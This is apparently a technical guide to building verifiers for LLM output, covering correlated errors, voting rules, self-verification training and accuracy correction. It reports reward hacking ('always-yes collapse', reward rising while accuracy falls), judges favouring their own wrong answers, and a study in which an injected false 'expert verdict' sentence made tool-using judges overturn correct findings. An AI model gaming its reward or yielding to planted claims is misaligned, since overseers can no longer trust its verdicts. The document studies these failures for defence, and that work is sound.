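### A second opinion helps only if its misses differ

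Instead of replacing a lenient verifier, a builder can add another and reject anything that either one rejects. In the example with 1,000 answers, the lenient verifier misses 60 of 80 errors. How much a second check with the same TNR of 25% adds depends on which errors it catches:

| Second check's misses | Caught among the 60 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the first check's | 0 | 60 |
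| Independent of the first check's | 15 | 45 |
| As different as possible | 20 | 40 |

The extra check also adds false alarms. If each verifier has a TPR of 95% and their false alarms are independent, the number of right answers rejected rises from 46 to about 90.

To distinguish these cases, the builder needs the second verifier's TNR on the errors that the first one missed, not its overall TNR. Song's review experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found few of the errors planted in its own work, provides the data to calculate this directly. In one run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, another fresh Claude session found 8 and GPT-5.4 found 29.

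GPT-5.4 was clearly the more useful second reviewer, but it tended to miss the same errors as Claude. It found 63% of the errors Claude had found but only 31% of those Claude had missed.

A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more of the errors than two Claude reviews did, whichever runs were combined. The mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0–42.7% for the Claude pairs.

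Some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. On the pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which was not significantly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, did no better than Claude did reviewing its own work.

The results also varied by kind of work. Claude had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7% against GPT-5.4's 37.2%, but GPT-5.4 was well ahead of Claude on tutorials, at 42.1% against 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

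An unrelated model can also raise false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of those, the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. This is a particular risk when the verifier is older than the generator.

### A different provider is not a guarantee

A verifier from another company may still miss the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on one leaderboard. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones did.

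Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among newer models that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

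p + ρ × (1 − p).

With an error rate of 8%, a second judge from another company would repeat about 60% of the first judge's errors and disagree with only about 40%, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as Gemini models were with one another (0.40).

Bad labels may account for part of that 0.56. If the answer key is wrong about an item, every accurate judge will appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels added little to their apparent errors. For judges with an apparent error rate of 8%, bad labels on even 2% of the items would account for a quarter of those errors.

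Errors by small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by frontier judges, but the small judges were wrong on about a third of the items, so the low correlation alone doesn't make them good second opinions. On one dataset, a vote among six frontier and five open-weight judges was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On the other dataset, the mixed panel reached 71.3% and the three models 68.0%.

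#### What a panel is worth

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain roughly as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges were therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

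The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items in the main test, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. In two other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed and counted the majority view as correct, so some of the shared "errors" are reasonable minority readings. Arithmetic steps are less ambiguous, so the number of effective votes could be higher there.

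A different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that gives each permitted answer a probability and writes no text. They gave the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors to three ordinary language models, which repeated 96.0% of the errors. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about 50%. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge among the cheaper models.

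Human disagreement also accounts for some of the overlap here. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of them.

### Outside tests

Model verifiers do best on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and smaller gains on questions of fact, where a verifier needs the same knowledge as the generator. Although model verifiers work well on Sudoku and the logic puzzles, they are least needed there because a short program can check a solution perfectly.

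Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared the two kinds of check in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to combine four numbers to make 24, colour graphs so that no linked points shared a colour, and plan how to stack blocks. They also used a harder version of the block task, Mystery Blocksworld, with disguised names for the objects and actions.

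In the self-check loop, GPT-4 judged its own solution and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In the other conditions, a *sound verifier*, a program that accepts every valid solution and no invalid one, gave the verdict:

| Task | One attempt | Self-check loop | Sound verifier, told only right or wrong | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
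| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, and leniency was not the main reason. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its comments on colourings often cited links that didn't exist in the graph. Self-checking lowered its colouring score from 16% to 2%, so it must have discarded most of its own valid colourings.

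A builder should therefore measure a verifier's TPR before making it stricter. GPT-4 was a much better verifier on the other two tasks, with a TPR of 79% and a TNR of 90% on Game of 24, and 85% and 81% on Blocksworld. These results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so they show that a self-check can reject too many correct answers, but they don't show that current models do.

The sound verifier helped mainly because it let GPT-4 guess repeatedly without losing a right answer. Asking the same question 25 times without feedback worked better on every task than 15 rounds of right-or-wrong feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback matters little. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error in each plan raised the score from 60% to 87%.

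#### Tests that share the model's misunderstanding

Most outside tests are not sound in this sense. Software tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail, and the model may have written the tests itself.

Suppose a model misreads the library bill and writes a program that applies the 40-dollar discount to each branch. The program returns 180 − 40 = 140 dollars. If the model writes a test from the same misreading, the test also checks for 140, and the program passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for example from the code or its comments.

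*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in agents that wrote engineering simulations. Among 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation, 71 (28.5%) had an error or untested assumption in both the code and the agent's own reference calculation. Because it examined only failures, the study doesn't measure how common this is among all submissions.

A model's tests detect more faults if it writes them before the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models write tests for the same tasks. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

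Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the subtlest fault for each task. Writing tests first is still an easy improvement, but the builder should also run them on a solution known to be right, because Yin and colleagues found that checking programs written in advance often reject valid work.

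Tests by human developers have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) notes that the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, sometimes don't run the code that a patch changes, or accept behaviour that only looks right. *UTBoost* (2025) added stronger tests and found that 92 of 584 patches (15.7%) that had passed in SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened subset, were wrong. A failed test is therefore often better evidence than a passed one, so a builder can reject work that fails a trusted test and have another verifier check work that passes.

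#### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a sound verifier for mathematics, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. But someone has to translate the problem into Lean's language first. If the translation of the library bill leaves out the discount, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong answer, that each branch pays 180 dollars.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that Lean accepted as well formed for 87.2% of them. Two model judges agreed that the translation had the right meaning for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed most of the difference, finding real errors in the translations of 23.8% of all the statements.

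Feedback from Lean was partly responsible. It helped the agent repair many translations that Lean had rejected, but nearly half of the improvement consisted of statements that the judges then rejected for their meaning. An agent that revises until a checker accepts may change the claim's meaning instead of correcting the error.

Newer models seem to do much better. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the judges rejected 54 of the models' well-formed translations, but a closer review by two other model set-ups classified only 4 of them as real errors. Textbook statements are relatively short and standard, so a builder with more unusual material should still have someone compare the formal statement with the original.

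### A judge with tools can ignore what it finds

A model that can run code or query a database seems to combine the flexibility of a judge with the reliability of a test. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge sticks to its evidence. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, could inspect an agent's result themselves when judging whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers then added one false sentence claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

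The sentence made judges reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Their reversals were more common in the runs where they had investigated more.

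On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success, so the main effect was to lower the TPR. On SWE-bench Verified, false claims of success did more damage, so the judge accepted more faulty patches. This matters for coding agents, which often end their reports by claiming that everything works. False claims had about half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the judge's instructions.

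Brown and colleagues reduced the harmful reversals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5% by adding a line that told the judge not to trust earlier verdicts. The same line cut helpful reversals, in which the note had corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. They wrote it knowing what kind of false claim to expect, so it may work less well against other kinds.

Keeping earlier verdicts out of the judge's input is safer. When a test can settle the question, its result should determine the verdict, and no model should be able to overrule it.

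### Compare candidates on the errors that get through

None of these studies can tell a builder how much two particular verifiers overlap on a particular task. A small trial can. Run the current verifier on labelled work, collect the errors it misses, and give those to each candidate along with the right answers it accepted. Here are made-up results for the example with 60 missed errors and 874 accepted right answers:

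| Added check | Missed errors caught, of 60 | Right answers lost, of 874 | Accepted answers that are right | Total verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.6% | 1.6 points |
| Same model in another session | 5 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0 points |
| Unrelated model | 20 | 40 | 95.4% | 3.4 points |
| Software tests | 30 | 5 | 96.7% | 4.7 points |

The unrelated model catches four times as many of the missed errors as the same model does, but it also rejects four times as many right answers. The choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The tests do better on both measures here, though the builder could add the unrelated model if it catches errors that the tests miss.

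With 60 missed errors, the margin on a catch rate of one third is about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the unrelated model from the same model, but not to choose between two candidates that catch 20 and 24 of the errors. Each new version of the generator needs a new trial.

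## Make the verifier stricter without making it reject everything

A builder who has no better verifier can try to improve the lenient one. New prompts, voting and training can all raise its TNR, but so can rejecting more answers whether or not they are right. The builder therefore also has to check how each change affects the TPR.

### Two ways to double the TNR

Take the lenient verifier from earlier, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 25%, and suppose that two different changes each double its TNR:

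| | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier | 95% | 25% | 20 |
| Change A: revoke a third of its acceptances at random | 63% | 50% | 13 |
| Change B: notice more errors | 85% | 50% | 35 |

Change A does no better than rejecting a third of the verifier's acceptances at random, which removes a third of the correct acceptances and a third of the false ones. On a graph of TPR against the false-acceptance rate, random rejection moves the verifier along a straight line towards the origin, where it accepts nothing. The slope of that line is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, TPR ÷ (1 − TNR), which stays at 1.27. Change B raises the ratio to 1.7, which puts the verifier above the line.

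A point above the line doesn't prove that the verifier is better. If the old verifier gives scores, raising its acceptance threshold traces a curve that usually bulges above the line. If that curve already passes through a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 50%, change B is no better than raising the threshold. A fair test compares the two verifiers' TNRs at the same TPR, but most studies publish only one point per verifier, so a rise in J is usually the best evidence available.

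### Demand a test that could fail

Some checks are so loose that almost any answer passes. Jin and colleagues took 255 medical answers that Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted and, for each one, had the model check a different answer to the same question. It accepted the second answer too in 187 cases (73%). Where the two answers were a plain "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A developer can run this test on any verifier in an afternoon.

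Their repair, MirageCheck, rechecks only the answers that the verifier has accepted. The same model does all the work, in separate sessions that see different things. Suppose it has looked at a chest X-ray with a shadow in the right lung, answered "left lung" and approved that answer. (The example is invented. The slip is an easy one, because X-rays normally show the patient's left on the viewer's right.)

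1. *Contrast.* In a fresh session, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says "right lung". Another session sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that separates them: is the shadow on the same side of the chest as the tip of the heart?
2. *Measure.* A new session sees the image and that question, but neither answer. It records that the shadow is on the opposite side. The record is now fixed.
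3. *Bind.* A last session sees the record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. The tip of the heart normally points to the patient's left, so the record supports "right lung", and MirageCheck revokes the acceptance.

The verifier uses the second answer to decide what to look for but doesn't count it as a vote. If the record had supported "left lung", the acceptance would have stood.

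In the library bill, the answer 740 adds 40 dollars for the last 4 of the 144 books, while 720 adds 20. The question for the second stage would be what 4 books cost at 5 dollars each. But Jin and colleagues tested the method only on medical images, so its value for arithmetic is unknown.

#### What it gained and what it cost

The strongest rival method that keeps the model from being swayed by the proposed answer was *self-grounded verification*, in which the model describes the relevant evidence before it sees the answer. These are averages over the six models, with the TPR worked out from balanced accuracy:

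| | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 81.4% | 29.0% | 10 |
| Self-grounded verification | 74.0% | 40.6% | 15 |
| MirageCheck | 64.5% | 55.2% | 20 |

MirageCheck's false-acceptance rate was 14.6 points below that of self-grounded verification and 26 points below that of the plain check. (The first gap is 19.4 points in the paper's averages by dataset, which don't quite match its averages by model.) J nearly doubled, so the verifier became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. But it also rejected 17 more of every 100 correct answers than the plain check did.

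Whether that is a good trade depends on how many answers are wrong. In a sample from the study, the models answered about 41% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 45% to 50%. If only 80 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same change in the two rates would reject 21 more wrong answers and 155 more right ones.

Jin and colleagues also compared MirageCheck with random rejection on one dataset, PMC-VQA, where MirageCheck cut false acceptances from 72.5% to 40.3% but raised false alarms from 14.8% to 31.4%. The random control was meant to revoke as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but the published rates imply that it revoked fewer than 10%, while MirageCheck revoked 20% of the correct acceptances and 44% of the false ones. This flaw doesn't change the conclusion, because random rejection at any rate would leave the likelihood ratio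 at 1.18, and MirageCheck raised it to 1.70.

A much simpler repair, tested on the same dataset, revokes an acceptance whenever a fresh attempt gives a different answer. It lowered false acceptances to 64.9% but raised false alarms to 18.7%, for a J of 16, compared with 13 for the plain check and 28 for MirageCheck. MirageCheck revoked so many more false acceptances that it must also have caught errors that a plain fresh attempt repeats. However, it needs about nine model calls per answer. It did better than a majority vote of nine plain checks, but the researchers ran those checks at temperature zero, which removes nearly all random variation, so the nine votes provided little more information than one.

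The last stage may be a weak point, because a verifier can have the fact that settles a question and still fail to apply it. In a small side experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five of the models to judge whether a marked region lay in, say, the left or right half of an image. When the models were given the exact coordinate that settled the question, 60% of their readable verdicts were right, compared with 55% without it.

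When the researchers fed verdicts back to the model for five rounds of revision, its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain check and stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck. The stricter check prevented the drop but didn't produce better answers.

#### One requirement at a time

A verifier can be more accurate when it checks each requirement separately instead of giving one overall verdict. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-20b judged whether responses followed instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The model's TPR was 47.7% when it judged each response as a whole and 87.3% when it judged one requirement at a time. Its TNR rose from 66.2% to 71.7%.

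Those two pairs of rates measure different things, because a response passes only if it meets every requirement. With three requirements and independent mistakes, the verifier would accept a fully correct response 0.873³, or 67%, of the time and reject a response with one failure 78% of the time. That gives a J of 45, still far above the 14 for whole responses. But the requirements came from the test's own records, and a checklist written by a model may leave some out.

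### Count rejections differently

Builders often combine several checks by majority vote. For a lenient verifier, this makes matters worse. Suppose the lenient verifier checks each step three times and its mistakes are independent:

| Rule | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95.0% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Reject if at least two of three reject | 99.3% | 15.6% | 15 |
| Reject if any of three rejects | 85.7% | 57.8% | 44 |

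Each check catches only a quarter of wrong steps, so two checks seldom both catch the same wrong step. A single rejection should count for more than an acceptance, because this verifier rejects wrong steps five times as often as correct ones.

Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when 14 models judged feedback on students' programs. A majority vote had a TNR of 19.2%. They proposed a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 models reject it. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. The rule was also less affected by missing verdicts, because a missing verdict doesn't count as a veto.

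At a TNR of 30.9%, more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still gets through, and other thresholds can't help much. Just over a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 models, so no voting rule could raise the TNR above about 75%. Reaching that limit would require rejecting feedback whenever any one model rejects it. The TPR would then be at most 84%, because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 16% of the valid feedback, and the other models' false alarms would probably lower it much further.

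Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own separated valid from invalid feedback better than the 14-model veto did, with a J of 37 compared to 26. Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, so they chose the veto threshold that minimized the largest error in that estimate. With 7.5% of items invalid, the veto wrongly accepts 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejects 4.2%, so the errors nearly cancel and the estimate is about one point too high. That cancellation doesn't help someone who wants to filter out bad items. Jain and colleagues also point out that the number of vetoes has to be chosen using labelled data, so "4 of 14" is not a general rule.

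#### Repeated checks by one model

A veto can also work with one model that checks the same proof several times. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof as soon as any check found an error. In their best version, the model first checks the whole proof. If the proof passes, the model checks each half, then each quarter, with the full proof as context. Three levels require at most seven checks, and proofs with obvious errors are rejected after the first.

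On 1,000 olympiad solutions graded by people, a single check by GPT-5-mini had a TPR of 91.7% and a TNR of about 66%. Using three levels of checks lowered the TPR to 85.0% but raised the TNR to 81.6%, so J rose from 58 to 67. Majority voting made almost no difference.

Part of the fall in TPR may not be real. The researchers read 20 of GPT-5-mini's supposed false alarms and judged that 10 identified serious errors the human graders had missed, 6 concerned minor slips, and 4 were nonsense. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The researchers were reviewing their own method, but the difference between the models is large enough to matter. A veto is safe only if the model's objections are usually real, and reading 20 of them is a quick way to check this.

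In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues filter out unfounded objections. To label a new proof, the verifier writes many separate analyses. When an analysis reports a fault, further model calls check whether the fault exists and justifies the score, and the analysis counts only if most of them agree. The proof then receives the lowest score given by any analysis, if enough analyses with that score are confirmed. If no objection is confirmed, the proof is labeled correct. Cases that remain unclear go to experts or are dropped. A majority vote makes sense for checking objections because confirming that a named fault is real is easier than finding it.

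### Train for honest self-assessment

Prompts and votes leave the model as it is. Training can change how it judges, provided that the reward favours accurate verdicts.

Models trained only to reach right final answers often call flawed proofs valid, so Shao and colleagues trained their verifier on experts' scores. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them as 1 (sound), 0.5 (slightly flawed) or 0 (broken). The verifier had to describe any faults and predict the score. Its reward was

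1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

This reward still gives full marks to a verifier that assigns a bad proof the right score by citing an error that isn't there, so the training rewards lucky rejections. To fix this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's predicted scores stayed the same.

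#### Paying a model to admit its errors

The model that writes the proofs also has to score them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a reward for the self-assessment, which depends on how close the self-assigned score is to the verifier's and on the quality of the analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the total reward is:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
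|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the accurate claim earns the highest reward. Writing a good proof earns a much higher reward than admitting to a bad one, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

The table is less reassuring when the model is unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its proof is sound and a 40% chance that it is broken. Claiming 1 earns 0.60 on average, claiming 0.5 earns 0.58, and claiming 0 earns 0.55, so the model does best by calling the proof sound. This reward teaches a model to state its best guess, but a self-check needs more caution when a missed error does serious harm.

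*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) sets a still lower bar for labelling an answer right. Its models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, write a solution and a verdict in one reply. A right answer labelled right earns 1, a right answer labelled wrong earns 0.5, a wrong answer labelled wrong earns 0.25, and a wrong answer labelled right earns nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the label "right" earns p on average and the label "wrong" earns 0.25 + 0.25p. The label "right" therefore earns more whenever p is above one third, even if the answer is probably wrong. Pan and colleagues report better self-verification than earlier methods, in 51–71% of the training time, but a builder who needs a high TNR should change the rewards. By the same arithmetic, giving 0.95 for a right answer labelled wrong and 0.45 for a wrong answer labelled wrong would raise the break-even point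 to 90%, though these values are untested.

#### How good is the evidence?

Shao and colleagues don't publish a TPR or TNR for the trained self-check. They show that the proofs the model scored highest among 32 attempts were much better than average. But the verifier that supplied the training reward also judged the proofs' quality, so the result partly shows that the model learned to match that verifier's scores. Human experts provided stronger evidence when they found that proofs which passed all 64 checks solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

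*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* isolates the effect of training on verdicts. The researchers trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. Each batch for the judges contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would earn just half the reward. All the models then judged solutions by another model:

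| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped every model, but it helped the largest one barely more than training to solve did. The scores are plain accuracy, which could hide a low TNR. The researchers also left out every problem the model got wrong on all of its attempts. This keeps training stable, but it removes the problems where a self-check is most likely to repeat the model's mistake.

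Higher final accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has become better at checking its answers. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models on 1,730 examples, many of which included critiques written by a stronger model that had been told whether the answer was right. The smaller model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 56.7% to 66.4%, compared with 57.1% after ordinary training on the same questions. The critiques clearly helped, but the model could also revise its answer up to three times, and final accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers it accepted or how many right ones it rejected.

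#### When a model's own verdicts are the reward

DeepSeekMath-V2's generator learns from a separate verifier anchored to experts' labels. Without such an anchor, training meant to make a verifier stricter can instead teach it to approve everything. Dash and colleagues had one model write responses and judge them, using its own verdicts as the reward. The model can then raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Approving more is easier, and the researchers call the result *always-yes collapse*. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

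They prevented it by mixing in labelled examples, adding recent responses on which repeated checks agreed, and penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. With all three, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. But in a simpler version of the method, making the penalty five times larger lowered the score from 75.6% to 74.8%, probably because the verifier began to reject good work. With an outside verifier, gpt-oss-20b, the score reached 82.4%, though after twice as many steps.

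Majority votes are no safer as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model earned rewards for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. According to their survey, a little outside checking can help a lot. In one study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, screening the majority answer with the proof checker Lean led to an average score of 35.4%, compared with 35.6% when using the correct answers.

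### Hide the author or steer the model

If a judge favours text that it recognises, disguising the text should reduce that bias. The simplest way is to remove names, though Khullar and colleagues found that a name makes little difference once the work is in the user's message. The judge may still recognise the author from the writing style.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms. The judge then chose between that answer and another model's, on questions about long passages. The first two columns cover pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. The last column covers all pairs with exactly one right answer:

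| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, two words changed | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

All four judges chose their own wrong answers less often. But Mistral-Small-24B also chose its own right answers less often, which cancelled the gain, so it had only become less likely to choose its own work. DeepSeek-V3, which showed the strongest harmful self-preference among the study's five main judges, lost 2.8 points overall. Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges tested. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality, so worse writing doesn't explain the results.

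Hiding the author is a less certain explanation for these results. Kimi-K2's ability to pick out its own answers fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. In a second experiment, an outside model rewrote Llama-3.3-70B's programs in a different coding style. When Llama compared its programs with GPT-3.5's, its accuracy on pairs where its own program was wrong rose from 23% to 55%, while its ability to recognise its own code stayed at about 14%. Something other than recognition must have changed, perhaps just how familiar the code looked.

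When Mahbub and Feng disguised the other model's answer more thoroughly, by having the judge paraphrase it into the judge's own style, harmful self-preference increased. They argue that with the difference in style gone, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Rewording an answer can't help a verifier that makes the same error itself, such as computing 144 × 5 as 740.

Steering the model's activations can also overcorrect. Mahbub and Feng cite an earlier experiment that steered judges away from self-preference. In their reading, the steering reversed about half of the cases in which a judge had rightly chosen its own answer, but the percentages they quote are too unclear to confirm that figure. When Phan and colleagues steered a model towards error correction, it also rejected more correct solutions in a few cases. Most builders can't use steering anyway, because they have no access to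 the model's internals.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Studies seem to disagree about whether a verifier should reason for longer before it gives a verdict. They measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | How often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one | Lower |
| Pandit and colleagues | Balanced F1 against experts' labels on Hard2Verify | Higher |
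| Roytburg and colleagues | How much more often a judge votes for its own wrong answers than for other models' | No consistent change |
| Khullar and colleagues | How much more leniently a model rates work that the conversation presents as its own | No consistent change |

The first two measures improve whenever the verifier gets better at spotting errors of any kind, but the last two are differences, so they improve only if the verifier stops judging its own work differently from other work.

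All four results can hold for the same model. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, and longer reasoning lowers these rates to 35% and 25%. Chen and colleagues would record a 25-point improvement, while Roytburg and colleagues would record a 10-point excess both before and after. Longer reasoning can therefore reduce general leniency without reducing a model's tendency to favour its own answers, and this is the most sensible reading of the evidence so far. The evidence on that tendency is thinner, however, because Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of only one model.

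Extra compute can also go towards several separate checks with a veto, instead of longer reasoning in a single check. When Huang and colleagues tested both with GPT-5-mini, the separate checks gave a larger improvement per token. They can also run in parallel, which produces a verdict sooner. Builders can compare the two methods on labelled solutions from their own model, using equal compute and comparing TNRs at the same TPR.

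## Correct the reported scores and set the bar by the cost of a missed error

Even a carefully chosen, stricter verifier misses some errors, so its verdicts misstate the generator's accuracy. The builder also has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one more miss. Both problems can be solved with simple arithmetic if the builder knows the verifier's TPR and TNR, but small mistakes in those rates can change the answers a lot.

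### Recover the true accuracy from the pass rate

The *pass rate*, p, is the share of steps that the verifier accepts. It combines correct steps that pass with wrong steps that pass. If a is the generator's true accuracy, then

p = a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for a gives

a = (p + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, whose denominator is Youden's J, for model judges.

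The lenient verifier from earlier, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 25%, passes 93.4% of 1,000 steps. The corrected accuracy is (0.934 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.20, or 92%.

It is a coincidence that the raw figure was only 1.4 points off. This verifier passes 75% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones, so its overall pass rate must fall between 75% and 95%, whatever the generator's accuracy. A generator that got only 60% of its steps right would have a pass rate of 87%.

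*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applies the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. Its TPR was 87.1% and its TNR was 96.8%, with "same" as the positive class. Correcting for these rates lowers a raw overlap of 6% to 3.3% but hardly changes an overlap of 20%. The study reports raw and corrected figures side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes each result.

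### Small errors in the two rates

Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the numbers above it. The lenient verifier has a J of 0.20, so each extra point in the pass rate adds five points to the corrected accuracy. Mistakes in the TPR and TNR matter too:

| Estimated TPR | Estimated TNR | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 20% | 89.3% |
| 95% | 30% | 93.6% |
| 94% | 25% | 96.8% |
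| 96% | 25% | 87.6% |

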